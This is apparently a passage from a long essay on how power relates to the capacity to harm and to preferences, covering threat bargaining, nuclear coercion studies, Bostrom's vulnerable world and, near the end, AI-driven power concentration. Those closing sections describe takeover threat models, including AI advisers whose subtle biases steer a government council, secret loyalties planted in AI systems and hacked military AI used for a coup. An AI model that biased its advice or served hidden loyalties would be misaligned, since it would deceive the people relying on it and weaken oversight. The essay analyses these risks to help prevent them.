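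Ingham and Lovett could reply that even if everyone knows what the master wants today, nobody knows what he will want next year. That is true of most masters, but it makes their argument against him depend on doubts about how he may change. Hume gave much the same reason for feeling uneasy near someone who has no strong motive to spare us. Pettit would reject this result because he thinks the second ground for concern remains however small the chance of interference is. They also disagree about secret powers. If only A knows about the button, B already acts as though no one would press it, so A does not seem to dominate B by Ingham and Lovett's test. Pettit thinks B is dominated without knowing it.

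Simpson could also say that these replies depend on civic virtue after all. The two men near the park keep quiet because they expect other people to be decent. Lovett and Pettit can answer that other people's disapproval is external to each would-be attacker. This is true of each attacker, but the villagers taken together have nobody else to disapprove of them. Ingham and Lovett themselves say that a republic needs citizens with enough virtue to help restrain their officials.

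The replies do give a reason to divide control of dangerous things. Suppose that the gentle owner's device needs two keys. On Pettit's account, she dominates the people around her if she holds both, unless her aversion to using the device is as disabling as a phobia. If an equally gentle neighbour holds one of the keys, the two of them do not dominate anyone, provided they have no plan for using the keys together and neither would dare to suggest it. The device could still destroy the same houses, but only if both holders became willing to use it and one of them raised the idea with the other.

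## Threats and the preferences that make them work

The holder of a dangerous device can sometimes profit from it without using it. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that "the power to hurt is bargaining power," and he contrasted it with brute force. A thief who can break open a safe doesn't need the owner's help, but one who needs the combination has to get the owner to reveal it, and his ability to hurt the owner is useful mainly while he can still offer not to.

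### A threat and an assurance

Schelling pointed out that a threat has to come with an assurance. "Your money or your life" works only if the victim believes that the robber will shoot him if he refuses and will not shoot him if he pays. In the button example, only the retaliatory A offers both a credible threat and a credible assurance. The peaceable A offers only the assurance, and the destructive A offers only the threat.

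For each belief, the most that B would pay is 10 times the difference between the chance that he suffers harm if he refuses and the chance that he suffers it if he pays. The last row of the table adds a retaliatory A whose faulty button goes off four times in five even when she doesn't press it.

| A, if B knows her type | Chance of harm after a refusal | Chance of harm after a payment | Most that B would pay |
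|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Destructive | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Retaliatory | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Retaliatory, with a faulty button | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |

The owner of the faulty button is as dangerous as the ordinary retaliatory A and just as willing to punish a refusal, but B will not pay her 3. She would do better to spend money on repairing the button than on appearing aggressive.

The difference between the two chances has the same form as Dahl's measure of power, except that here B's choice changes how likely A is to harm him. A threat therefore gives A influence over B only if B has some influence over whether she harms him.

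### When B is unsure what A wants

If A is retaliatory with probability p and otherwise peaceable, B pays her when p is above 0.3. When p is below 0.3, he refuses, and A presses the button if she is retaliatory. She then gets 1 instead of 3 and he loses 10, although both would have preferred the payment.

Because A's influence depends on her reputation, a retaliatory A may have no influence until she has hurt someone. If A can choose how much to demand, she can get any sum below 10p, which is B's expected loss from refusing. A rumour that raises p from 0.4 to 0.6 is therefore worth about 2 to her, whether or not it is true.

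If B mistakes a retaliatory A for a peaceable one, A would like to prove that she is retaliatory, but she can't do so by spending money. Persuading B to pay would raise a retaliatory A's utility by 2, from 1 to 3, and a peaceable A's by 3, from 0 to 3. A peaceable A would therefore be willing to match any public spending that a retaliatory A would find worthwhile. The retaliatory A needs a signal that peaceable people dislike sending more than she does, most obviously punishing somebody.

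This gives peaceable people a reason to punish too. Suppose A will meet two people in B's position, and the second sees what happens to the first. Let p be 0.2, so that neither would pay if he were the only one. If the first refuses, a peaceable A loses 1 by pressing, but she may get 3 from the second. She can't press every time, because the second person would then learn nothing from seeing her press, and he would refuse. In equilibrium, she presses with probability 7/12. The first person therefore expects harm with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 7/12 = 2/3 if he refuses, so he pays. With two people to meet, the first pays whenever p is above 0.09, which is 0.3 squared.

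The peaceable A dislikes pressing as much as before, but she is prepared to do it because she wants the second payment. Her taste for harm therefore doesn't reliably predict what she will do when other people are watching. Even a very small suspicion that someone is vindictive can make her victims pay if she has many more people to threaten.

### Threats that bind the person who makes them

Once B has refused, A's threat has failed, and a peaceable A has no reason to carry it out. The mathematician John Nash avoided this difficulty in 1953 by assuming that people can bind themselves to their threats. His 1950 theory of bargaining, as Rausser and Swinnen note, took as given what each party gets if they fail to agree. The parties then settle on the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over this fallback. In the 1953 version, each party first chooses a threat, which it must carry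 out if the parties don't agree, so the threats determine the fallback.

Suppose the peaceable A threatens to press unless she and B agree on a payment t. If they fail to agree, she gets −1 and B gets −10. If they agree, she gets t and he gets −t. Her gain from agreeing is therefore t + 1 and his is 10 − t. The product of these gains is greatest when they are equal, so the payment is 4.5. If A would instead enjoy pressing and get 1 from it, her gain from agreeing is t − 1, B's is still 10 − t, and the payment is 5.5.

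| A | Payment if she decides after B's move | Payment if threats and agreements bind |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceable | 0 | 4.5 |
| Destructive | 0 | 5.5 |
| Retaliatory | 3 | 5.5 |

The first column keeps the fixed demand of 3 from the original game, while the second lets the parties bargain over the amount. The peaceable A now does almost as well as the others. So does the destructive A, because a binding agreement provides the assurance she could not otherwise give.

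Unlike in the original game, the strength of A's feelings matters in the second column. If her distaste for pressing is c, B pays her (10 − c)/2, so each additional unit of distaste reduces the payment by half a unit. She will still make the threat as long as c is below 10, meaning that pressing would hurt her less than it would hurt B. If B has an identical button and feels the same way about using it, the two threats cancel out and neither pays.

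Nash knew he was assuming a lot. He remarked that people who make threats don't usually want to carry them out for their own sake, so something has to compel them. A machine that presses the button unless B pays would be enough, as long as B can see it and A can't switch it off. B could protect himself by acting first, for example by putting his money out of his own reach.

Whether capacity alone explains who gets paid therefore depends largely on whether such machines are available. If A can bind herself, we can predict the payment fairly well from the harm she could do, and her tastes change it by 1 in our example. If she can't, her tastes determine whether she gets anything. Braham and Holler could fairly add that the machine belongs in the game form because it gives A a new move, and that a peaceable A with the machine has a power she would lack with only a button.

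### What it costs to threaten, and what it costs to refuse

The economist John Harsanyi improved on Dahl by including costs, which the formulas of Dahl and of Shapley and Shubik had left out. In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, Harsanyi (1962) argued that we need to know what it costs A to acquire or use her power and what it would cost B not to comply, as well as how A changes B's behaviour. He called B's cost of not complying the strength of A's power. Rausser and Swinnen credit Harsanyi with bringing mathematical rigour to the study of social power, which they say only sociologists had studied until the early 1960s, but this overlooks Dahl, a political scientist, and Shapley and Shubik, who published their voting index in 1954.

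Suppose one retaliatory A has a button that would cost B 10, and another has a button that would cost B 3.50. Each demands 3, and B pays both. If we treat having a working button as the act in Dahl's formula, both get the same score, because B's behaviour changes by the same amount. But the strengths of their power are 10 and 3.50. If both raised their demands to 4, B would pay only the first.

Costs to A can matter as much. If A has to spend 4 on guards and maintenance to extract a payment of 3, she controls B's behaviour perfectly but loses money. Unlike those expenses, the cost of carrying out a threat falls on A only when the threat fails. If she had offered B a reward instead, she would have had to pay it each time he complied.

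Riker mentioned Harsanyi's additions in a footnote but left them out of his comparison because he held that they did not affect the basic theory. In the button case, though, they take account of preferences, which a bare count of effects leaves out. The strength of A's power is 10 if B knows she is retaliatory and 0 if he knows she is either of the other types. If he is unsure whether she is retaliatory or peaceable, it is 10p.

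Harsanyi developed a separate measure for cases in which each party can put pressure on the other. *Interpersonal Power*, an encyclopedia article, lists the strength and costs of power alongside its amount, scope and domain, and reports much disagreement about which of these constitute power. A reader of Harsanyi need not choose among them, because a single number would hide the difference between an A whose power is strong but has high costs and an A whose power is weak but has low costs.

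### Measuring what A's sympathy could do

Daniele De Luca's *A mathematical theory of power* combines the capacity to harm with the preferences of the person who has it. It defines A's potential power over B as her ability to make him promises or threats, and measures it by how much her sympathy for him could change his welfare.

Let f be A's sympathy, a number between −1 and 1. At 0 she is indifferent to B, near 1 she cares almost only about his welfare, and near −1 she wants almost only to hurt him. If B's own preferences stay fixed, A chooses whatever maximises

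f × (B's utility) + (1 − |f|) × (A's own utility)

De Luca works out B's welfare for each value of f, takes the distance from his welfare when f is 0, and adds up these distances over the whole range:

P = ∫ |π(f) − π(0)| df, with f running from −1 to 1

Here π(f) is B's average welfare in the equilibria of the game. Dividing P by the difference between B's best and worst outcomes makes different games comparable.

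De Luca's main illustration is a game in which God decides whether a man is saved, worth 100 to him, or damned, worth −100. God is indifferent, and the man has no move. God would save him with any sympathy for him above 0 and damn him with any below 0, so P is 200. Dividing P by the range of 200 gives 1, the highest possible score, while the man has no potential power over God.

We can apply this to the button by leaving out the payment, so that A either presses or doesn't. The peaceable A dislikes pressing by 1. If her sympathy is −g, pressing is worth 10g − (1 − g) to her, which is positive when g is above 1/11. B therefore loses 10 over ten elevenths of the negative range and nothing elsewhere, so A's potential power is 10/11, or about 0.91. The destructive A presses unless her sympathy is above 1/11. Compared with the harm she would do anyway, sympathy could spare B a loss of 10 over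 ten elevenths of the positive range, so her potential power is also about 0.91.

If A prefers one of the two options by c, her score is 10/(10 + c). An owner who preferred not pressing by 90 would score only 0.1. On De Luca's measure, then, the owner of a terrible device is less powerful the more averse she is to using it, with no sudden drop where aversion becomes phobia. An owner who preferred pressing by 90 would also score 0.1. That would be absurd as a measure of the danger B was in, but it makes some sense for a measure of promises and threats, because B could hardly hope to talk her out of pressing.

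We can't use the score to predict who gets paid, because the peaceable A and the destructive A have the same score. De Luca does not claim that we can. He says that potential power does not necessarily become actual power, and that it is not easy to predict when it will. For that to happen, he says, B must at least have some potential power over A. The man in the example can do nothing for God, so God has nothing to demand from him. B can pay A, but he will offer to only if he expects her to treat him better in return.

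### Does having nuclear weapons help states get their way?

Nuclear weapons are a natural test, because they give some states an enormous capacity to harm that they have almost never used. If refusing a demand would bring harm H with probability p, the target should accept any demand that would hurt it less than pH, assuming it expects to be safe if it complies. A larger H lets a threat work with a smaller p, but p is also likely to shrink as H grows, because using such a weapon would have severe consequences for the state that used it. The numbers below are invented.

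| Threat | Loss to the target | Chance that the challenger would carry it out | Expected loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limited conventional attack | 10 | 1/2 | 5 |
| A nuclear attack over a disputed island | 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1 |
| A nuclear attack by a state fighting for survival | 1,000 | 1/10 | 100 |

A target asked to give up something worth 3 would yield to the first and third threats but not the second. *Winning with the bomb* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) describes the same trade-off for nuclear weapons. They make full escalation more harmful but less probable, so we cannot tell from theory alone whether they raise the expected harm of a crisis.

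Beardsley and Asal studied crises from 1945 to 2000 in the International Crisis Behavior data set and found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail against nonnuclear opponents than against nuclear ones. Crises between a nuclear and a nonnuclear state were also much shorter than crises between two nonnuclear states. Beardsley and Asal take this to mean that opponents of nuclear states expect a crisis to harm them more, and so give way sooner.

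In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) reach the opposite conclusion about threats. They study compellent threats, Schelling's term for threats meant to make an opponent act rather than deter it from acting. Their data set contains 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. Because some states made demands jointly, there are 242 challenger-target pairs. A threat counts as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

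| Comparison | Success rate of nuclear challengers | Success rate of the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| All threats, against threats by nonnuclear challengers | 20% | 32% |
| Only the challenger has nuclear weapons, against all other cases | 16% | 33% |
| Statistical model, all targets | 29% | 41% |
| Statistical model, nonnuclear targets only | 24% | 40% |

The model adjusts for factors such as conventional strength, past conflicts and what was at stake. Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude that nuclear weapons don't help threats succeed. They don't conclude that the weapons make threats less effective, because the 12-point difference between the adjusted rates for all targets is not statistically significant. The result was the same when they counted warheads instead of recording only whether a state had any, and when they counted a threat as successful even if the challenger used a little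 force or got only part of what it wanted.

The nuclear figures rest on few cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann list 41 failures and ten successes, and three of the successes are a single demand that Bosnian Serb forces withdraw their artillery from Sarajevo, counted once each for France, Britain and the United States. If we nevertheless treat all the cases as independent, a rough 95 per cent interval for the difference in raw success rates runs from 25 percentage points worse for nuclear challengers to 1 point better. That interval is hard to reconcile with a large nuclear advantage, if the threats made by nuclear and non-nuclear challengers are comparable.

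Individual cases help explain the result. In 1979 the United States could not get Iran to release the hostages in its embassy, although releasing them would have done little harm to Iran's security. Britain's nuclear weapons did not persuade Egypt to reopen the Suez Canal in 1956, or Argentina to leave the Falkland Islands in 1982. Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that nuclear weapons are of little use for rescuing hostages or taking territory, and could destroy the thing in dispute. No challenger on the list of failures was fighting for its survival, so each target had good reason to doubt that the challenger would accept the political consequences of a nuclear attack.

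### Taking a chance

Schelling answered this doubt by arguing that a state that would never deliberately start a nuclear war could still do things that make one more likely, such as putting its forces on alert. Suppose a nuclear attack would mean a loss of 1,000 for the target and 500 for the challenger. The target will give up something worth 3 if refusing brings more than a 0.3 per cent risk of attack. At that level of risk, the challenger's expected loss is about 1.5, which is less than the 3 it hopes to gain. Threatening to take the risk can therefore be worthwhile, even though deliberately starting the war would be insane.

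The challenger still needs a way to commit itself, because running the risk after a refusal brings it nothing. Schelling relied on the fact that crises are hard to control, so a government may be unable to remove a danger it has created. According to Sechser and Fuhrmann, leaders dislike losing control and seldom try this. Nuclear challengers made a show of force in 78 per cent of the episodes and other challengers in 74 per cent, which is not a significant difference. Among the failures, Sechser and Fuhrmann find serious nuclear brinkmanship only in the Soviet–Chinese crisis of 1969 and the Indian–Pakistani crisis of 2001–2002.

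A more usable weapon may help more than a more destructive one. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a nuclear state can coerce a nuclear rival if it has an effective limited conventional option and could also retaliate after a nuclear attack. The rival then has to yield or escalate in a way that it believes would do it too much harm. Such a strategy is difficult to arrange, because an army that has to avoid provoking a nuclear response may be unable to win. But the argument fits the first row of the table of invented threats, where a loss of 10 that the challenger might well inflict counts for more than a loss of 1,000 that it almost certainly wouldn't.

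### Why the two studies disagree

Sechser and Fuhrmann think the crisis data used by Beardsley and Asal are unsuitable for studying threats, because about 85 per cent of the observations contain no coercive threat. For example, when Belgian paratroopers in American aircraft rescued hostages from the Congo in 1964, the Soviet Union only denounced the operation, but the data set records a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union. Studies of coercion have also often counted the 1991 Gulf War as an American success, although Iraq rejected the demand to leave Kuwait and the coalition had to expel its army by force.

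The political scientist Matthew Kroenig, who also found that nuclear advantages help states win crises, defended the data on the blog Duck of Minerva. He said that scholars had long accepted the data and that they had held up over time. This is a weak reply to the complaint about threats, since scholars can use a data set for decades to answer a question it doesn't fit. A better reply is that the two sides measure different things. A state that prevails without making a demand has still prevailed, and someone interested in power may want to count that case.

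Sechser and Fuhrmann's data have the opposite limitation. They include threats made through troop movements as well as words, but omit targets that give way before anyone threatens them. This is the problem of anticipated reactions again. If nuclear weapons are most effective against opponents who yield early, the remaining threats will be aimed at opponents who are the most stubborn or who most doubt the challenger's will. Nuclear states could then have a poor record with explicit threats because their weapons had already led the more easily coerced opponents to yield.

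Sechser and Fuhrmann say that the only conclusive test of this objection would be to hand out nuclear weapons at random, so they use three substitutes. First, they examine the failed threats and find that most were not over vital interests. Second, they compare the stakes and find that 51 per cent of nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, against 72 per cent for other challengers, so nuclear states were not simply picking harder fights. Third, they jointly estimate the chance that a state makes a threat and the chance that the threat succeeds, and the result stays much the same. These checks make the objection less likely to explain everything, but modelling when states make threats can't directly measure the concessions they got without making any.

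In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) criticise both sides for neglecting how states select themselves into crises. If both governments know about a nuclear advantage beforehand, they will already have considered it when deciding whether to enter the crisis. How they signal their resolve during the crisis then decides the outcome. Downes and Glaser expect a large advantage to matter more when the governments had not considered it at the start. They find that 30 per cent of nuclear compellence attempts succeeded, which they describe as uncommon but real success.

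A nuclear state may also take what it wants instead of compelling another state to give it up. Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, raises the possibility that such a state could seize territory with ordinary troops while its nuclear weapons deter the victim from resisting, and gives Russia's intervention in Ukraine as an example. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear weapons may be good for deterrence, and say that their results do not show that the weapons have no compellent value.

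Destructive capacity is therefore a poor predictor of whether a state's explicit demands will succeed, though it may be a better predictor of what others dare to do to that state or refrain from asking of it. This is a problem for anyone who treats the size of an arsenal as a measure of general influence, but much less so for a capacity theorist who follows Baldwin in asking what the power is a power to do. In 1979, anyone counting American warheads could tell that the United States was able to destroy Tehran, but could not tell from the count whether Iran would release the hostages.

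## Power over the long-term future when many could destroy it

In 1979 only a few governments could have destroyed Tehran. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He calls this scenario "easy nukes".

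Governments would have tried to keep the method secret. But physicists who suddenly lost their jobs would have worked out why, and no police force could have collected all the world's glass and batteries. Bostrom thinks hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city, some out of hatred, some for extortion and some out of curiosity.

He calls the people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them the "apocalyptic residual". The danger depends on how many of them are also able to do it, because a person is harmless while they lack either the motive or the means.

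The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

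Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way. Either way, the condition about motives makes the hypothesis partly a claim about preferences. A world in which bombs are easy to make but nobody would ever use one is no longer in the default condition.

### A thousand devices

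Suppose 1,000 people each own a device that could cause a global catastrophe, and none can stop another from using theirs. Each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of using it over the next century. The chance that they all refrain is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe is about 63 per cent. If none of them would ever use their device, the chance of catastrophe is zero, even though each could still do as much damage as before.

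In terms of effectivity, each of the 1,000 people can force a catastrophe whatever the others do. Survival requires all of them to refrain, so even 999 acting together cannot guarantee it.

| Chance that each person acts | Chance of catastrophe | Chance that one person's choice decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Almost 100% | Almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 90% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

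The last column shows the chance that the other 999 people all refrain, since the remaining person's choice matters only if they do. Each person's choice is therefore more likely to matter when the others are more peaceful, and even in the safest of these worlds, any one person could still destroy the long-term future.

The first row assumes, as the Penrose–Banzhaf index does, that each person is as likely to act as not. Each person's index is then 1/2^999, practically zero, because somebody else almost always causes the catastrophe anyway. Concluding that these people are nearly powerless would be a serious mistake.

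On Dowding's view of power, which Lukes and Haglund quote, the third column measures only decisiveness, and each device gives its owner the same power in every row. That is a sensible way to describe the devices, but it doesn't help us predict whether anyone will survive.

A device is also much more useful to an owner who wants a catastrophe than to one who wants everyone to live. If an owner does nothing, the chance of a catastrophe is 63 per cent. She can use her device to make a catastrophe certain, but she can't use it to reduce the chance of one.

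The behavioural account gives a different result again, because it measures each owner's power by her effect on what others do. People might well leave the cities if they thought a catastrophe was more likely than not. But taking away one person's device would lower the risk by only about 0.04 percentage points, which would hardly persuade anyone to move back. Each owner therefore has almost no power on this account, although the thousand together could empty the cities, like the investors who can sway a government only as a group.

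The 63 per cent figure assumes that people's choices to act are independent. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that nobody would ever act and an even chance that each person would act with probability 0.2 per cent. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe falls to 43 per cent, because the people willing to act are now all in one of the two scenarios. If it takes many attacks to devastate civilisation, imitation would instead raise the chance of catastrophe. Bostrom expects that a first attack would give other people the idea.

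Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses a model with one parameter for how lethal a civilisation's biotechnology is, which roughly corresponds to capacity, and another for its psychology and society, which roughly corresponds to willingness. Even with optimistic values for the second parameter, our civilisation's median survival time in the model is decades to centuries. Half of the surviving civilisations perish in each further period of that length, so after 80 such periods about one in 10^24 is left.

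### Ending the future and steering it

In such a world, the power to cause a catastrophe is more widely spread than in one where only a few governments have it. But someone who can cause a catastrophe may have no say over what happens if none occurs.

Suppose that a single government could impose any of ten constitutions on the whole world, but could not find or disarm the 1,000 owners. It would have only a 37 per cent chance of getting the future it picks, because every owner would have to hold back. Each owner can choose only between a catastrophe and whatever the government has chosen, so a thousand people have the power to end the future but only the government can steer it.

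An owner could try to influence the long-term future by threatening to use her device, but this would work only if the government believed both her threat and her assurance that she would hold back if it complied. If one owner demanded the first constitution and another the second, the government could not satisfy both.

"Ending the future" may also be too strong a description. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that human extinction need not leave our part of the universe empty. If most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If no species did, he guesses there is around a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle this region. Together, these guesses imply roughly a 75 per cent chance that somebody would take our place. A person who killed everyone would then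 have an enormous effect on the future but hardly control it, because they would mostly be changing who has it, without any say in who gets it or what they do with it.

Steering the long-term future requires a choice whose effects last. MacAskill prefers a definition of "lock-in" by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on which a feature of society is locked in once we have become much less uncertain about how it will turn out. He objects to defining a society as locked in when nobody is able to change it, because this leaves out one of the main cases, in which rulers could change their minds and reform society but will instead keep shaping it in the same way.

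This definition depends on rulers' preferences as well as their abilities. Suppose a world dictator could choose any of the ten constitutions at any time. All ten futures remain open to him for as long as he rules, but if we know that he is devoted to the first constitution and will never reconsider, only that one is at all likely. MacAskill adds that a ruler need not secure his position for ever at the start. If he can secure it for ten years, he may use that time to secure it for another twenty, and then for forty.

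Preventing destruction can also increase somebody's power to steer the long-term future. Bostrom thinks that in a world of easy bombs, states would need to be able to intercept almost anyone who began preparing an attack. He describes a system where everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, computers look for suspicious activity, and officers respond. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. He deliberately leaves most of the arguments against such a system to others. An obvious one is that whoever ran it could find political opponents as easily as the 1,000 owners. Hanson warns against relying too much on governance.

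### Would a benevolent ruler count?

Recent writers on extreme power concentration worry about this second kind of power. They fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could replace the workers, soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers have always needed, which would let a very small group control everyone else. Their definitions differ on whether to include a ruler who has such control but means well.

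In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Stead and Hobbs borrow from Weber and define power as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". These could be the outcomes the actor favours now or any it might come to favour. Suppose two people own identical devices that could cause a catastrophe. On the first reading, an owner who wants a catastrophe has power over whether it happens, but an owner who wants to prevent one does not. On the second reading, either owner can secure a catastrophe, but neither can secure survival.

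On their account, extreme concentration has three conditions. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses it to disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They say that power must "actually be exercised" in a way that disempowers others before it causes harm. A benevolent actor with overwhelming capacity who left others' rights and institutions alone would therefore meet only the first condition.

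The second condition is harder to apply than it looks. Stead and Hobbs count the loss of wages to automation as a way of disempowering people. Suppose a company that means no harm sells machines that do everyone's work more cheaply. Most people can no longer bargain by withholding their labour, though the company has not used its power against them in any ordinary sense. If this counts as exercising power, a company can do it unintentionally, and its good intentions protect people much less.

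In *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar worries that a handful of people could gain "the power to make all of the important decisions about the future". In her fictional scenario, the executives of an AI company are strong enough to seize control of a government council and dictate terms to other countries, but "they don't need to". The council relies on their AI systems for advice, and small biases in that advice bring every major decision into line with what the executives want. Anyone who looked only for a coup would miss this influence. Someone using the behavioural account would detect it if they could work out what the council would have decided with honest advice.

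Hadshar does count a benevolent dictator. People might be rich and safe under one, but they would have no political voice, fewer values would shape the future, and the ruler might never question his own. She grants that losing a political voice matters less to someone who values political power only as protection against tyranny. If a dictator could permanently guarantee everyone's welfare, such a person would see no further need for political power.

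In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes the danger slightly differently, as a few people "de facto controlling the political decisions that matter". "De facto" suggests control that somebody is using, so this phrase, unlike the earlier one, seems to exclude a person who could overrule every parliament in the world but never does.

| Account | Benevolent holder who makes the decisions | Benevolent holder who leaves them to others |
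|---|---|---|
| Stead and Hobbs | Counts if most people lose power and cannot get it back | Does not count |
| Hadshar's profile | Counts | Counts, if "power" means ability |
| Hadshar's interview | Counts | Does not count on a literal reading |

Hadshar's reasons for worrying are closer to the capacity account than her wording in the interview is. She says that people who live on handouts from a well-meaning state are less secure than people who can strike. She also imagines the head of an AI company who takes over the world and then gives everyone the vote out of conviction, and says she does not want to be in the position of trying that. This resembles the republican complaint about the kindly master, except that Hadshar mainly worries that the kindness might end.

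The definitions matter less for prevention than one might expect. Stead and Hobbs wouldn't count the restrained holder, but they still want to look for ways to intervene at all three stages, including the first, when an actor is only acquiring power. This is sensible because it may be too late to stop a ruler who has begun to disempower people. Hadshar's suggestions include training AI systems to obey the law, testing them for secret loyalties to particular people, and giving courts and legislatures access to the best systems.

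Some measures would only change who is in a position to take over. Tests for secret loyalties make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but Hadshar notes that they might also remove its means of resisting an abusive government. Government oversight of companies has the opposite effect. Someone who looks only at capacity may see little gain in either case, while someone who trusts one side more will see a large gain. But people disagree about which side to trust.

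Sharing dangerous capabilities makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it may also worsen the problem of the thousand devices by adding to the number of people who could cause a catastrophe. Hadshar recognises this, and recommends sharing the best systems widely only when it is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies. A single holder with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe is safer in this respect than a thousand such holders. But Hadshar suspects that people willing to seize power tend to have other bad traits. If the single holder had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, he would be about as dangerous as fifty holders with a 0.1 per cent chance each.

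### Watching abilities or watching wishes

Halving the number of devices lowers the chance of catastrophe from 63 to 39 per cent, and so does halving each owner's chance of acting. The arithmetic gives no general reason to prefer either approach, so the choice depends on what we can find out and change.

One reason to focus on capacity is that ownership can change. Suppose a peaceful woman owns the only device, but it passes to a new owner every five years, and each new owner has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to use it. Over a century, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one of the twenty successors is willing. An owner's preferences can also change. Hadshar warns that people who start with good intentions have no incentive to keep serving others once their position is secure. Knowing the rightful owner's preferences is also not enough if somebody else can steal the device.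 In one of Hadshar's scenarios, a country or company hacks into another's military AI systems and uses them to stage a coup.

Preferences are also very hard to know precisely enough. The risk from 1,000 owners stays below 1 per cent only if each one's chance of acting is below about 1 in 100,000. We could be 95 per cent confident of that from a peaceful record only if it covered about 300,000 similar people for a century each.

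Limiting what one person can do alone avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose the 1,000 people worked in 500 fixed pairs, and each pair shared a device that needed both partners' consent. If each person still had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being willing to use it, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.05 per cent. The chance would be higher if one partner could persuade the other, but the arrangement would help even if we knew very little about either of them.

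The case for tracking preferences is strongest when a few people account for most of the danger. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates this with calculations about engineered plagues. If 180,000 people with the relevant knowledge each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ends civilisation, civilisation has a median lifespan of 3.8 years. If creating such a plague also requires a great deal of money, so that only 2,755 entities can attempt it, the median rises to 251 years. But if just one of those entities has a 15 per cent chance per year, the median falls to 4.2 years.

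In that last case, disarming the other 2,754 entities would raise the median only from 4.2 to about 4.3 years, while stopping the one dangerous entity would bring it back to about 251. An inspector who could watch only a few entities, and chose them by their laboratories and money without considering their motives, would probably watch the wrong ones.

Bostrom makes a similar point about nuclear states. If only one in a million actors able to launch a first strike would choose to, it isn't very alarming that a handful can. He is more worried about technology that gives ordinary governments a reason to strike, for example by making it much safer to attack first. A government might then start a war it didn't want because it feared its rival was about to attack. To predict this, we would need to know what each government expects of the other as well as what it wants. Bostrom thinks friendlier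 attitudes would help a great deal, and that the situation would be much less alarming between countries like Finland and Sweden.

He is far less hopeful about changing preferences when almost anyone could cause mass destruction. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because the number of destroyers needed to devastate civilisation could plausibly lie anywhere within several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10 per cent of a range three orders wide, or 5 per cent of a range six orders wide.

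Screening can still help while few people have the means to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a test keeps out nine in ten of those who would act. With 1,000 owners, the risk falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. With a million owners, each just as likely to act, the test would still let through about a hundred people willing to cause a catastrophe, any one of whom could do so. Bostrom therefore recommends screening the staff of certain laboratories in the early years of a dangerous technology, mainly to gain time for other measures.

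New technology might eventually weaken the argument that owners change and die. MacAskill thinks future rulers may be able to live indefinitely, design successors who share their values, and alter their own minds to make certain preferences permanent. The neighbours of a gentle ruler who did this would have less reason to fear her heirs or a change of heart, but it would be useless for the neighbours of a cruel one to wait for him to die or mellow. The preferences of the first person to gain such control would matter far more than those of any past ruler, so it would be reckless not to ask about them beforehand.
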